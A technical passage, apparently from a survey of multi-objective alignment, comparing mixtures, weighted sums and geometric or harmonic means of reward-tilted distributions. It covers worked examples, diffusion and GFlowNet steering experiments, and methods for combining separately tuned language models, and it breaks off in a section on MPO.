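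The theorem also shows that distributions with the same averages can score differently on the soft-min criterion. The distribution that matches the mixture's averages gives A 32% of the time, B 32%, C 26% and D 10%. It produces more compromises than the mixture but offsets them with many more answers that are both useless and harmful. Its total under the soft-min criterion is 1.08, compared with zero for the mixture. A developer who prefers the mixture must have a reason to care about more than the averages.

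### The case for coverage

The best reason to use the mixture is that people may want different outputs. If a share πₖ of users want answers distributed as qₖ, the mixture matches what the whole population wants. Every output also keeps at least πₖ times its probability under qₖ, since q_mix(x) ≥ πₖqₖ(x). With two equal groups, no output becomes more than twice as rare as it is under either group's distribution. The geometric mean makes A six times rarer than it is under q₁, and the harmonic mean makes it over 300 times rarer. Researchers call the aim of serving people who disagree "pluralistic alignment".

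Razafindralambo and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for every order r between 0 and 1. With equal weights, the combined model gives each output a probability at least as high as the geometric average of its probabilities under the components. The proof has two steps:

- For positive r, the power mean is at least the geometric average. At r = 0 the two are equal.
- For r up to 1, the power mean is at most the arithmetic mean, whose total over all outputs is 1. Rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one therefore cannot lower any of them.

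The guarantee fails outside this range, and for negative r it fails on outputs where the components disagree strongly. In the example, the geometric average of A's two probabilities is 0.0054, but the harmonic mean gives A 0.0030. In the paper's tests on image and text classifiers, the best order was close to the range from 0 to 1. Those tests reward a model for giving high probability to the right label, but if A is an answer nobody should receive, its low probability under the harmonic mean is an advantage.

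Coverage also matters if users see several outputs and choose the best. The next table shows the expected lowest unhelpfulness and the expected lowest harmfulness among independent draws from each distribution.

| Rule | One draw | Two draws | Four draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.50 and 0.49 | 0.25 and 0.24 | 0.06 and 0.06 |
| Weighted sum | 0.42 and 0.34 | 0.25 and 0.19 | 0.15 and 0.10 |
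| Soft worst case | 0.31 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.29 |

The mixture is worst with one draw and best with four. The soft worst case barely improves with more draws because nearly every draw is C.

*Few for Many* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into an objective for sets of solutions. The aim is a small set, say five, that serves many objectives, say a hundred, as a few versions of an advertisement might serve a varied audience. For each objective, the method takes the lowest loss achieved by any solution in the set and measures its gap from the ideal value. It then minimises the largest weighted gap. If there are at least as many solutions as objectives, the best set includes a specialist for each objective, like the components of the mixture.

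The soft-min loss requires each output to do well on at least one objective, whereas this set objective requires each objective to have at least one output that does well on it. A batch containing only copies of A would have a low soft-min loss on every output, but no output would do well on the harmfulness objective. The mixture covers both objectives because the KL penalty and the constants πₖ/Zₖ keep both components in use.

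Covering all the objectives through random draws takes more draws as the number of objectives grows. With 100 objectives and equal weights, each draw has a 1% chance of coming from any given component, and it takes about 519 draws on average to see them all. Lin and colleagues avoid this by having each solution serve a group of objectives. If users can say what they want, the system doesn't need to cover every preference at random. Yao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *In-Context Preference-Conditioned Pareto Set Learning from Limited Offline Data*, train a network that builds a model from past observations of a problem. That model takes a stated preference and returns a matching solution.

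The choice of metric for a set of outputs also affects whether specialists score well. Hypervolume, which Tan and colleagues report, depends on a reference point, usually the worst value of each cost. A single output scores the product of its improvements on that point, so it scores zero if it has the worst value on any objective. In the four-answer example, with the reference point at 1 for both costs, the set {A, B} has a hypervolume of zero and C alone has 0.49. Hypervolume therefore rewards variety only among outputs that do better than the worst value on every objective.

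### Choosing between the rules

A weighted sum suits losses that the developer can weigh against each other and that matter mainly in total. For example, the developer of a customer service system might trade answer length against accuracy over thousands of conversations. An occasional long answer does little harm if answers are short on average.

A worst-case loss fits better when an output has to pass every test. A chatbot's answer to a risky question should be both useful and safe, and a drug that binds well is useless if nobody can make it. Showing the user several answers does not remove this requirement. A safe refusal does not make dangerous instructions shown beside it any less dangerous, so the lowest harmfulness in the batch is the wrong measure of safety.

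The soft worst-case rule gave the best result when C was available, but it depends on the base model being able to produce a good compromise. If we remove C from the example and rescale the other base probabilities, the rule produces D, which is no use to anyone, 27% of the time. A and B are each as bad as possible on one objective, so they score only slightly better than D under this rule. D's share is 0.5% under the weighted sum and less than 0.01% under the mixture.

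The mixture fits when different outputs suit different people or uses and each output needs to suit only one. Whether it is better than a compromise also depends on how good the compromise is. Suppose half of a system's users care only about f₁ and half only about f₂, and the system must give each user one answer without knowing their group. Answer C, with a loss of 0.3 for everyone, is then better than an even random choice between A and B, which has an average loss of 0.5. If C's loss were 0.6 for everyone, the random choice would be better. If the system knew each user's group, it could give each user whichever of A and B suits them, with no need for a random choice or a compromise.

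A developer can also combine the rules. In the risky-prompt example, safety should apply to every answer, but a mixture could still cover different tastes in style or political viewpoint. Let g be the safety cost and let L be the soft-min loss over the other objectives. Minimising

E_q[ L + g/λ ] + KL(q‖p₀)

gives a distribution proportional to q_mix exp(−g/λ). Every output now pays for its own harmfulness, and the other objectives still produce a mixture. The shares can change, because components that often produce harmful outputs lose weight.

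### When models only approximate the optimum

Like the proof for one objective, these comparisons let q be any distribution, and trained networks only approximate the exact solutions. Mixtures tolerate such errors well. If a trained model q̂ₖ replaces each optimum qₖ, the convexity of KL divergence gives

KL(q̂_mix‖q_mix) ≤ Σₖ πₖ KL(q̂ₖ‖qₖ),

so the mixture's error is at most the average error of its components.

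Geometric and harmonic means of trained models have no such protection, because they depend on the ratios between very small probabilities. The exact q₂ gives A about 0.003% of the time. If the trained version gives A 1% of the time, with the probabilities of its other answers scaled down to match, its KL divergence from q₂ is only 0.05. A's share then rises from 48.8% to 49.3% in the mixture, from 16% to 78% in the geometric mean, and from 0.3% to 50% in the harmonic mean. A slightly imperfect safety model can therefore undo most of the benefit of combining models by geometric or harmonic means. Training one model directly on the weighted sum or worst-case loss avoids this problem, since it doesn't multiply or divide the probabilities of separately trained models.

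Sampling accuracy differs in a similar way. Yoon and colleagues combined GFlowNets that had learned different rewards on a 32-by-32 grid, where they could calculate the correct distribution. They measured error as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which ranges from 0 to 2. The error was 0.003 for weighted sums of rewards, which give mixtures, but between 0.10 and 0.12 when they left out the weights that track how likely each model was to reach the current cell. For three harmonic means, where their method is only approximate, the errors were 0.14, 0.18 and 0.23.

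A limited network can also bring back the gap in the Pareto front. The argument that weighted sums miss nothing on averages assumes that any two distributions can be averaged, but a single network may be unable to represent the result. Suppose the only networks a developer can train have expected costs of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). No weighted sum selects the third network. Drawing between the first two with equal probability gives (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the third on both costs. This benefit is separate from coverage, because it comes from reaching average costs that no single network in the set achieves.

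## Experiments on molecule and image generators

The proofs give exact formulas for the best distributions, but a developer still has to draw outputs from them. With a separate model for each objective, they can pick one at random and generate from it. Tan and colleagues had only one pre-trained molecule generator and some programs that score molecules, so they tried to steer the generator while it ran.

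The generator is a diffusion model. In training, a program adds noise to real examples in many small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to undo each step. To generate an output, the model starts from pure noise x_T, samples a slightly cleaner version x_{T−1}, and continues step by step to the finished output x₀. Each sample comes from a normal distribution whose mean the network computes from the current state.

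### Weighted resampling

Weighted resampling approximates a distribution p₀W, such as the mixture, in three steps:

1. Draw M candidates from the base model.
2. Compute W for each candidate.
3. Keep one candidate, choosing it with probability proportional to its weight.

Soft best-of-n sampling is the version for one objective, with W = exp(−f/λ). The method is exact only in the limit of many candidates. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves a bound on the error,

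KL(q⋆‖q_M) ≤ log(1 + V/M),

where q_M is the distribution of the candidate kept and V is the variance of the weight under the base, divided by the square of its mean. The error therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/M, and the paper shows that no faster rate is possible in general.

The proof works for any positive weight, so it also covers the mixture. In the risky-prompt example, V is almost exactly 1, which gives a bound of 0.22 for four candidates and 0.06 for sixteen. Most of the damage at M = 4 comes from the cases, about 2.6% of the total, where all four candidates are the useless and harmful answer D and the program has to keep one of them. The exact mixture produces D less than 0.01% of the time.

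Low temperatures need far more candidates. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's bound becomes sinh²(1/(2λ))/M. By this bound, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 for any base model takes 3 candidates at a temperature of 1 and about 55,000 at a temperature of 0.1.

### Resampling at every denoising step

Inference-time Multi-target Generation (IMG), the algorithm of Tan and colleagues, resamples after every denoising step so it can abandon poor candidates early. When good molecules are rare, this avoids the waste of generating thousands of finished ones and discarding nearly all of them.

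IMG works on a batch of 64 molecules, each with its own vector of temperatures. At each step, the model draws M possible next states for every molecule and pools all 64 × M. A program scores each pooled state once on every objective. Each molecule then takes the pooled state with the highest weight under its own temperatures. With 100 denoising steps and M = 16, a run uses 64 × 16 × 100 = 102,400 evaluations.

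The test was a drug-design problem with a single target protein, 5ndu in the Protein Data Bank. The base generator, DiffSBDD, was trained on 100,000 pairs of proteins and molecules that bind to them. The three objectives were a docking program's estimate of binding strength, a score for ease of synthesis, and a score for resemblance to known drugs.

The three baselines were evolutionary algorithms that use the same generator. They add noise to a population of 64 molecules, denoise them with the model, and select the best for the next round. One baseline, EGD, also exchanges parts between the noisy molecules. Of the other two, one selects by the mean of the three costs and the other by SPEA2, a standard fitness score for several objectives. EGD's code was not public, so Tan and colleagues wrote their own version.

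They compared the methods by hypervolume, the total volume covered by the molecules' improvements over the worst values, with any overlap counted only once. For example, two molecules with improvements of (0.9, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9, 0.5) cover 0.225 each but share 0.125, so the pair's hypervolume is 0.325. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Evaluations | IMG | EGD | Evolution by mean cost | Evolution by SPEA2 |
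|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,600 | 0.573 | 0.538 | 0.537 | 0.515 |
| 51,200 | 0.645 | 0.575 | 0.562 | 0.525 |
| 102,400 | 0.697 | 0.573 | 0.582 | 0.552 |
| 204,800 | 0.741 | – | – | – |

With the fewest evaluations, IMG's lead over EGD is about one standard deviation between runs, so it could be chance. At 102,400 evaluations, its lead over the best baseline is 0.115, about three standard deviations. IMG took 3 hours 42 minutes, compared with more than 10 hours for each baseline. IMG was still improving at 102,400 evaluations, when the evolutionary methods had nearly stopped.

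IMG also needed fewer evaluations when it started from a good population. When EGD ran for 32,000 evaluations and IMG continued from its final population for another 51,200, the hypervolume reached 0.745. IMG alone needed 204,800 evaluations to reach that value.

IMG produced fewer Pareto-optimal molecules, meaning those that no other molecule in the same batch beats. At 102,400 evaluations it had 7.7 on average, while EGD and SPEA2 had 19 each. More than 50 of IMG's 64 molecules were therefore worse than another in the batch. But a high count does not show that the molecules are good, since many molecules in a mediocre batch may not beat one another.

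Pooling the batches gives a fairer comparison. Tan and colleagues pooled 64 molecules from each of the four methods, after 204,800 evaluations per method, and found 31 that no other molecule in the pool beat. Of these, 16 came from IMG, 8 from evolution by mean cost, 6 from EGD and 1 from SPEA2. The pool's hypervolume was 0.810, compared with 0.764 for IMG's batch alone, so the older methods found some useful trade-offs that IMG missed.

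These results come from one protein and three runs, and the only baselines were evolutionary methods. They are still fair evidence that steering a generator during denoising works better than using it as a fixed component inside an evolutionary search.

It does not test the equality between the mixture and the soft-min optimum, because the run departs from the theorem in several ways:

- Each member takes the candidate with the highest weight, which the program then removes from the pool. The theorem requires a random draw in proportion to the weights. (The published pseudocode picks the lowest weight, which contradicts the text and looks like a slip.)
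- The worst value so far replaces each constant cₖ, which changes how much each objective counts.
- The program scores noisy, half-finished molecules, whereas the theorem is about the costs of finished ones.
- Each member chooses from the candidates of all 64 members, so its options are not a sample from its own next-step distribution.
- The run starts from a partly noised copy of a known molecule instead of pure noise. This changes the base distribution to one of variations on that molecule.

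Hypervolume measures how good the molecules are, so it could not reveal a failure of the equality, which is about how often each molecule appears.

### Tilting each step and tilting the result

Scoring half-finished molecules would be a problem even with unlimited candidates and exact constants. To get the right distribution of finished outputs, each step must use the expected future weight,

H(x_t) = E[ W(x₀) | x_t ],

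which is the average weight of the outputs that the base model would produce from the state x_t. The correct probability of the next state is

p(x_{t−1}|x_t) · H(x_{t−1}) / H(x_t).

When we multiply these over all the steps, every H cancels except the first and last. The probability of a whole path is then its base probability times W(x₀)/H(x_T). Pure noise contains almost no information about the finished output, so H(x_T) is close to the average of W, which is 1. Finished outputs therefore appear with probability p₀W, as intended. For a single objective, H is the desirability function from Todorov's control theory.

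If each step uses the weight of the current state instead, the path's probability contains the weights of all the intermediate states. It also contains a normalising factor for each step, and these do not cancel.

A two-step version of the risky-prompt example shows how large the error can be. The model first produces a rough draft and then a final answer. Draft 1 leads to A or D, and draft 2 leads to B or C. The base model chooses draft 1 60% of the time. The expected future weights are 0.81 for draft 1 and 1.28 for draft 2, so the correct first step chooses draft 1 49% of the time. The second step then turns draft 1 into A nearly every time, and the result is exactly the mixture.

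Now suppose the program scores each draft by the average costs of the answers it leads to. Draft 1 scores very badly because two thirds of its completions are D, even though the second step would have removed them. At a temperature of 0.1, the first step chooses Draft 1 only 0.6% of the time. The final answer is B 95% of the time and A less than 1% of the time, although the developer asked for an even split.

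A real generator has too many possible completions to average over, so every practical method estimates H. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025), a tutorial on these methods, defines the "soft value function" as the temperature times the logarithm of this average, and treats the methods as different approximations to the process that this function determines. *Diamond Maps* (2026) describes the function as intractable for standard diffusion models. According to *ATLAS* (2026), which steers a generator of disordered materials, the practical substitutes score either the noisy state or a prediction of the finished output. The prediction is an average over possible outputs, so it can fail in the same way as the draft score. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) adds that estimates at successive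 steps may be inconsistent with each other, although the true values must be consistent.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that tilting step by step is exact when an output consists of independent parts and its reward is the average of the parts' rewards. Each part is then tilted by its own share of the reward. Binding strength depends on the whole molecule, so it does not meet these conditions.

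In *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models*, Levy, Jain and colleagues (2026) estimate future weights by search. Their method treats partly denoised crystals as the branches of a tree. It completes some of them, scores the finished crystals, and averages the exponentiated scores back up the tree, so later passes favour branches with high-scoring completions. For one objective, the method converges to the correct tilted distribution as the search grows.

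With several objectives, their target is explicitly a mixture. The program draws a random preference vector, which sets the weight on each reward, then samples from the optimum for that weighted sum. They used this to look for crystals with both a high dielectric constant and a wide bandgap, two electrical properties that conflict.

One tree works for all the preferences because it stores a separate value for each objective and averages these values when needed. This averaging can overrate a branch. Suppose half of a branch's completions score 1 on one property and 0 on the other, and the other half score the reverse. At a temperature of 0.1, both values are 0.93, so their average is too. But with equal weights every completion has a reward of 0.5, so the correct value is 0.5. Levy and colleagues therefore call the method a search heuristic for their target. The bias disappears for preferences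 that put all their weight on one objective, and a mixture of those preferences gives the mixture of per-objective optima.

### Blending image generators

Image generators often have versions already tuned for a single reward. Combining these versions during generation avoids scoring half-finished images. Two methods from 2026 do this, but they are designed to reach the optimum for a weighted sum of rewards rather than the mixture.

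*Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) tunes one copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5 for each reward. At every denoising step, it averages the directions in which the tuned copies would move the image, using weights that the user can change without retraining.

This is only approximate, because the correct adjustment to each step, the gradient of log E[exp(r/λ) | x_t], is not linear in the reward. Cheng and colleagues replace it with the gradient of E[r | x_t]/λ, which is linear. They bound the error and warn that it can become large at low temperatures.

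Their main test used two rewards, one for how well an image matches its caption and one for how attractive it looks. They trained on 25 prompts about coloured objects and tested on 1,000 new ones, at a temperature of 0.1. The table shows average rewards when the two objectives have equal weight.

| Method | Match to caption | Attractiveness | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.22 | −0.14 | 5.5 |
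| Model retrained for these weights | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5.5 |
| Diffusion Blend | 0.27 | 0.21 | 11.1 |
| Diffusion Blend, one random copy per step | 0.31 | 0.14 | 5.6 |
| Averaging the copies' parameters | −0.12 | −0.04 | 5.5 |

Diffusion Blend has the same average reward, 0.24, as the model retrained for this exact combination. At weights of 0.2 and 0.8, its average reward is about 0.04 lower. Rewarded soup, which averages the parameters of the tuned copies, does much worse.

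The copy tuned only for captions scored 0.41 for captions and −0.17 for attractiveness, and the copy tuned only for attractiveness scored −0.19 and 0.47. A mixture that picked one of these copies at random for each image would average 0.11 and 0.15. Diffusion Blend is better on both rewards, as the theory predicts for averages, although the mixture covers the two extremes better. The mixture would beat rewarded soup on both rewards.

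Cheng and colleagues prove that using a randomly chosen copy at each step gives the same distribution of images as averaging the copies' directions, if the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous. This distribution is not a mixture. Sampling from a mixture would require choosing one copy at the start and using it for every step, just as a language model would have to keep the same copy for every token.

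Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, avoid the approximation by changing the problem. They optimise each denoising step separately, and its reward is the expected final reward if the base model completes the image. The optimal step multiplies the base probability by exp(E[r | x_{t−1}]/λ), up to a constant. Expectation is linear, so the optimal step for a weighted sum of rewards is exactly the weighted geometric mean of the tuned models' steps.

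Each of those steps is a normal distribution, with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and so is their geometric mean:

1/σ² = Σᵢ wᵢ/σᵢ² and μ = σ² Σᵢ wᵢμᵢ/σᵢ².

If the variances are equal, this just averages the means, as Diffusion Blend does. *DeRaDiff* (2026) derives the same sampler as an approximation.

The claim of no approximation error holds for the step-by-step problem, but the finished images do not follow the tilted distribution for the weighted reward. In the two-draft example, this rule applied to unhelpfulness alone gives answer A 88% of the time, while the true optimum gives it 97.6% of the time. Cheng and colleagues count the difference between the average reward and the average of its exponential as an error, but here it is part of the objective.

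Zhang and colleagues tested their method on the same base model and two rewards, with 32 images per prompt. With equal weights, it scored 0.61 for captions and 0.26 for attractiveness, while rewarded soup scored 0.38 and 0.04. Generation took twice as long because two models must run at every step. They did not run Diffusion Blend, which requires equal variances, whereas the variances of their tuned models differed. The scores in the two papers are not comparable, since the untuned model's caption score is 0.22 in one and −0.22 in the other.

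### Routing between GFlowNets

For GFlowNets, which generate objects piece by piece, a weighted sum of rewards gives a mixture. Yoon and colleagues sample from it by weighting each model's next-step probabilities according to how likely that model was to reach the current partial object. Many GFlowNets already estimate this probability during training. For the others, the program can compute it as it builds the object.

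On the 32-by-32 grid described earlier, the routed mixture's error stayed at 0.003 with two to five objectives. Two kinds of network trained jointly on all the rewards, with the user's preference as an input, had errors of 0.017 to 0.021 with two objectives and 0.035 to 0.048 with five. All errors are averages over 128 preference vectors.

This tests a mixture much more directly than the drug-design experiment does, because it compares the probabilities themselves. It confirms that separately trained models can produce an accurate mixture if the program updates their weights correctly.

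The molecule experiments in the same paper are less direct. The models assemble molecules from 72 fragments, and the rewards measure predicted binding to an enzyme, ease of synthesis and drug-likeness. To concentrate on the best molecules, Yoon and colleagues raise the weighted sum of rewards to the power of 32. In the soft-min problem with a uniform base, this corresponds to an outer coefficient of 1/32 instead of 1, so the target is no longer a mixture and the exactness proof does not apply.

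With all three objectives, routing reached a hypervolume of 0.67 to 0.68, compared with 0.67 and 0.65 for the two jointly trained networks. Routing's standard deviations were around 0.02, so the methods performed roughly equally well. Routing took about 35 milliseconds per molecule instead of 22, but a developer who adds an objective has to train only one new model.

The harmonic mean was also tested on molecules. With routing, 65% of the generated molecules scored highly on all three objectives, compared with 40% for the method of Garipov and colleagues. Their method needs a new classifier for each combination and took about 60 times as long per molecule.

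### Which targets allow efficient sampling

For some cost functions, there is probably no algorithm that samples the tilted distribution quickly. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, studied which ones, assuming access to the base model's exact scores. The score, which a diffusion network learns to estimate, is the gradient of the log-probability at a given noise level.

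Linear rewards are easy. If the reward is v·x, a weighted total of the output's coordinates, then the score of the tilted distribution at noise level σ is

v/√(1 − σ²) + s_σ( x + σ²v/√(1 − σ²) ),

where s_σ is the base model's score. A program can therefore run the ordinary denoising process, but query the network at a shifted point and add a constant.

Sampling can be intractable even when the reward penalises only the square of a single such total. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The base model gives each number a random sign, and the penalty is a large multiple of the squared total. If an equal split exists, the tilted distribution produces an equal split more than 99% of the time, so a fast sampler would solve the problem. The problem is NP-hard, and most complexity theorists doubt that fast randomised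 algorithms exist for such problems. The proof needs extremely large numbers in the penalty, and it leaves open whether milder penalties of this kind are easier.

*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, May 2026), by the same researchers, extends the easy cases to rewards that are convex functions of a few linear combinations of the coordinates. The sampler's running time grows exponentially with the number of combinations but only polynomially with the size of the output.

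The method uses the same identity as the soft-min theorem. For a reward of the form log Σᵢ wᵢ exp(vᵢ·x), the tilted distribution is a mixture of linear tilts with shares proportional to wᵢZᵢ. The algorithm places a function of this form just above the convex reward, samples from the resulting mixture, and accepts each sample with a probability that corrects for the gap.

If every cost is linear in the output, a program can therefore sample the optimum for the soft-min loss efficiently. More generally, the mixture is about as easy to sample as its hardest component, because a program can choose a component first and then sample from it. The soft worst-case loss has no similar guarantee. With linear costs, its reward is concave, and concave rewards can be intractable to sample from, as the squared penalty is.

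Moitra and colleagues also consider a Wasserstein penalty, which increases with how far each output moves instead of how much its probability changes. With this penalty, concave rewards become tractable and some convex ones become hard, roughly the reverse of what happens with KL.

These guarantees do not cover the drug-design experiment, because a docking program's estimate of binding is neither linear nor convex in the positions of the atoms. They also assume exact scores, which a trained network only approximates. How these errors affect reward-tilted sampling is largely an open question.

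## Experiments that combine separately aligned language models

Users can weigh several objectives in infinitely many ways, so a developer cannot train a language model for every set of preferences. There are usually only a few objectives, so many researchers tune one model for each and combine the models later. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes this as training once per objective instead of once per preference. Most of these methods are designed to reach the optimum of a weighted sum of rewards, so experiments with them test the geometric mean of the tuned models, not the mixture.

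### Multi-objective decoding

An early method of this kind, multi-objective decoding, combines the models' predictions while they write. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, derive its rule from the tuned models alone, without access to the rewards. If every model started from the same base and used the same temperature λ, running the Gibbs formula backwards recovers each reward up to a constant, as in DPO. The optimum for a weighted sum of these rewards, with weights wₖ that add up to one, is then the geometric mean from the comparison of weighted sums and mixtures:

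q(x) ∝ p₀(x) Πₖ ( qₖ(x)/p₀(x) )^wₖ = Πₖ qₖ(x)^wₖ.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no method of combining tuned models can work in general without a suitable penalty. In the risky-prompt example, a model tuned for helpfulness without a penalty always gives answer A, and one tuned for safety always gives B. They would do so whether C was a good compromise or a terrible one, so it is impossible to infer from the two models that C is the better choice. With a KL penalty at a temperature of 0.1, the models give C 2.4% and 1.6% of the time, which is enough to make C the most common answer in their geometric mean.

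*Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with three outputs, whose rewards are 1, 0 and 0.75 on one objective and 0, 1 and 0.75 on the other. The paper concludes that combining predictions cannot produce new behaviour such as the third output, but its example has no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, a uniform base model and a temperature of 0.1, each tuned model gives the third output 7.6% of the time, and their geometric mean gives it 86% of the time.

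The warning is still useful when the penalty is weak. At a temperature of 0.01, close to the setting in the paper's main experiments, each tuned model should give the third output about once in 70 billion responses. Training is very unlikely to get such a small probability right.

### From whole responses to single tokens

The geometric mean applies to whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. If s is the text so far, the exact probability of the next token t is

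q(t|s) ∝ G(s,t) Πₖ qₖ(t|s)^wₖ, with G(s,t) = Σ_c Πₖ qₖ(c|s,t)^wₖ,

where the sum runs over every possible completion c. The factor G is 1 if the models agree completely about how the text should continue, and smaller if they disagree. Calculating it would mean summing over an enormous number of completions, so multi-objective decoding leaves it out. What remains is easy to compute: take the weighted average of the models' logits, the scores that a network turns into next-token probabilities.

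The two-draft version of the risky-prompt example shows the effect. Draft 1 leads to A or D, and draft 2 leads to B or C. With equal weights, the two rules give these results.

| Rule | A: helpful but harmful | B: safe refusal | C: safe partial help | D: useless and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact geometric mean | 0.161 | 0.242 | 0.595 | 0.002 |
| Geometric mean at each step | 0.056 | 0.272 | 0.671 | 0.001 |

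The tuned models differ more in how they continue draft 2, where one nearly always writes C and the other B. G is therefore only 0.18 for draft 2, compared with 0.59 for draft 1. Leaving out G lowers the probability that the first step chooses draft 1 from 16% to 6%. This error happens to reduce harmful answers here, but it could increase them in another case.

Shi and colleagues also always pick the most likely token instead of sampling. They justify this by restating the goal as finding, among all responses whose weighted reward reaches some threshold, the one with the highest probability under the base model. The most likely response under the geometric mean solves this problem when the threshold is set to its own reward, because any response with a higher base probability and at least as much reward would be more likely under the geometric mean. However, picking the most likely token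 at every step does not always produce the most likely response, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may reduce performance.

The sampling method of Chan and colleagues corrects the token-level error by weighting each partial text and periodically replacing low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones. Its results approach the exact distribution as the number of texts grows, but are biased for any finite number.

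### Results and an error bound

In their main test, Shi and colleagues used PPO to tune three copies of LLaMA 2 7B, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on the three objectives, multi-objective decoding achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than averaging the models' parameters. It also did better on each pair of objectives. The percentage is hard to interpret because adding a constant to a reward changes it without changing which responses are better.

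Retraining a model on the combined reward worked better for harmlessness and humour, though it needs a new training run for every set of weights. In a separate safety test, a retrained version of DPO also did slightly better. On summaries of Reddit posts, multi-objective decoding generally did better than both retraining and parameter averaging.

The derivation assumes perfectly tuned models, so Shi and colleagues also bound the loss from imperfect ones. Let ε be the largest error in the log-probability of any output under any tuned model. Let C be an upper limit on the KL divergence of the tuned models from the base, with the base in first place, for both the exact optima and the trained versions. The combined model's total, reward minus penalty, then falls short of the best possible by at most

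2 exp(C) ε.

They treat C as a small constant because developers usually stop training before a model moves far from its base. This assumption is reasonable in the risky-prompt example at a temperature of 1, where C is about 0.11 and the bound is about 2.2ε. But at a temperature of 0.1, C is about 5.7 and the bound is about 600ε. If the safety model gives the harmful answer 1% of the time instead of 0.003%, ε is 5.8, and the bound is far too large to be useful when rewards vary by only 1.

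### Averaging the parameters

Multi-objective decoding has to run every tuned model for every token. A cheaper method, rewarded soups, averages the models' parameters and runs the single resulting network:

θ = Σₖ wₖθₖ.

The models must have the same architecture and starting point. Averaging their parameters works because networks fine-tuned from a common starting point often remain similar enough for the averaged network to perform well too.

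Shi and colleagues prove that, for the KL penalty and many others, there are cases in which no average of the tuned parameters gives the optimum for the weighted sum. Even when some average does, the best averaging weights may differ from the user's preference weights.

They give a simple example using attention, the part of a network that determines how strongly each token draws on the others. Attention multiplies the outputs of two parameter matrices, so reversing the signs of both leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. But averaging the parameters of the original and reversed networks equally makes both matrices zero, so attention spreads evenly over all available tokens. When the models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters is the same as averaging their logits.

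Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show with two parameters how averaging can miss the optimum. Suppose the rewards are

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The two rewards have their optima at (1, 1) and (3, −1), which average to (2, 0). The equally weighted sum of the rewards is highest at (2, −0.6), because the second reward is four times as sensitive to y. The average reward is −3.5 at (2, 0) and −2.6 at (2, −0.6).

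Xie and colleagues therefore tune each model on a blend of the rewards before averaging. In the example, blends of 60% and 40% lead to (2, −0.58), which is almost optimal for equal weights. The method does worse when a user cares only about the first objective. To recover that preference from the two blends, their formula weights the tuned models by 3 and −2, which gives (1, 0.06) instead of (1, 1). Rewarded soups would give (1, 1), because it already has a model for that objective.

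*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports, from tests with Mistral 7B, that merging models tuned for single objectives rarely gives good trade-offs when the objectives conflict.

Conditional language policy, the method of Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, trains the sets of parameters so that their averages work well. Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw random preference weights and average the parameter sets with those weights.
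2. Generate a response with the averaged network and calculate its weighted reward and KL penalty.
3. Use the result to update all the parameter sets.

At the end, a user can choose any weights and run a single network, as with rewarded soups.

Experiments on news summarisation compared conditional language policy with rewarded soups, using T5 models of 60 million to 770 million parameters. The rewards measured factual consistency, similarity to a reference summary, and overall quality. Conditional language policy generally did better at intermediate weights. Rewarded soups did better when all the weight was on one objective, as expected, because the method then uses a model trained only for that objective.

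In a separate comparison on 2,000 articles, Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged which summary better reflected the user's main preference. Conditional language policy's win rate was 4.9 percentage points higher than that of rewarded soups when it varied all the parameters, and 9.5 points higher when it varied only the attention layers. When it varied only the final layer, the version closest to the theory of combining logits, its win rate was 3.1 points lower than that of rewarded soups.

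### Changing the strength of the KL penalty

A similar calculation can change a tuned model's temperature without retraining it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start with a model q tuned at temperature λ. Since q/p₀ is proportional to exp(r/λ), the optimum at temperature λ/s is

q_s(x) ∝ p₀(x) ( q(x)/p₀(x) )^s = p₀(x)^(1−s) q(x)^s.

Setting s to 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and values above 1 weight the reward more heavily than the original training did. At each token, the method adds s times the tuned model's logits to 1 − s times the base model's logits, although the formula is again exact only for whole responses. Running two models doubles the time and memory.

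To test the approximation, Liu and colleagues tuned a T5 model to summarise Reddit posts at a temperature of 0.1. They then used realignment to imitate temperatures from 0.2 down to 0.01 and retrained models at those temperatures for comparison. PaLM 2, a Google language model, compared summaries for 1,000 posts. The realigned and retrained models performed similarly, even for values of s up to 10, and the results from both indicated that the original penalty had been too strong. A developer could therefore use realignment to find a good temperature and then retrain only once, which avoids the extra computation of running two models.

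Setting s too high still causes problems. When PaLM 2 had to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything, low values of s led to invented content. A value of 2 worked well in the example shown, but at 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and its text became incoherent.

A developer can also apply realignment to the mixture in the soft-min theorem, adjusting each component's temperature separately. The mixture weights πₖ stay the same if the system draws the objective before it starts generating text.

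### Choosing weights for the worst-off group

So far, the user or developer has chosen the weights. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, calculate weights that protect the group whose preferences the combined model serves worst. Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO) first subtracts λ log Zₖ from each reward, so that the best achievable total is zero for every group. The total for group k then simplifies:

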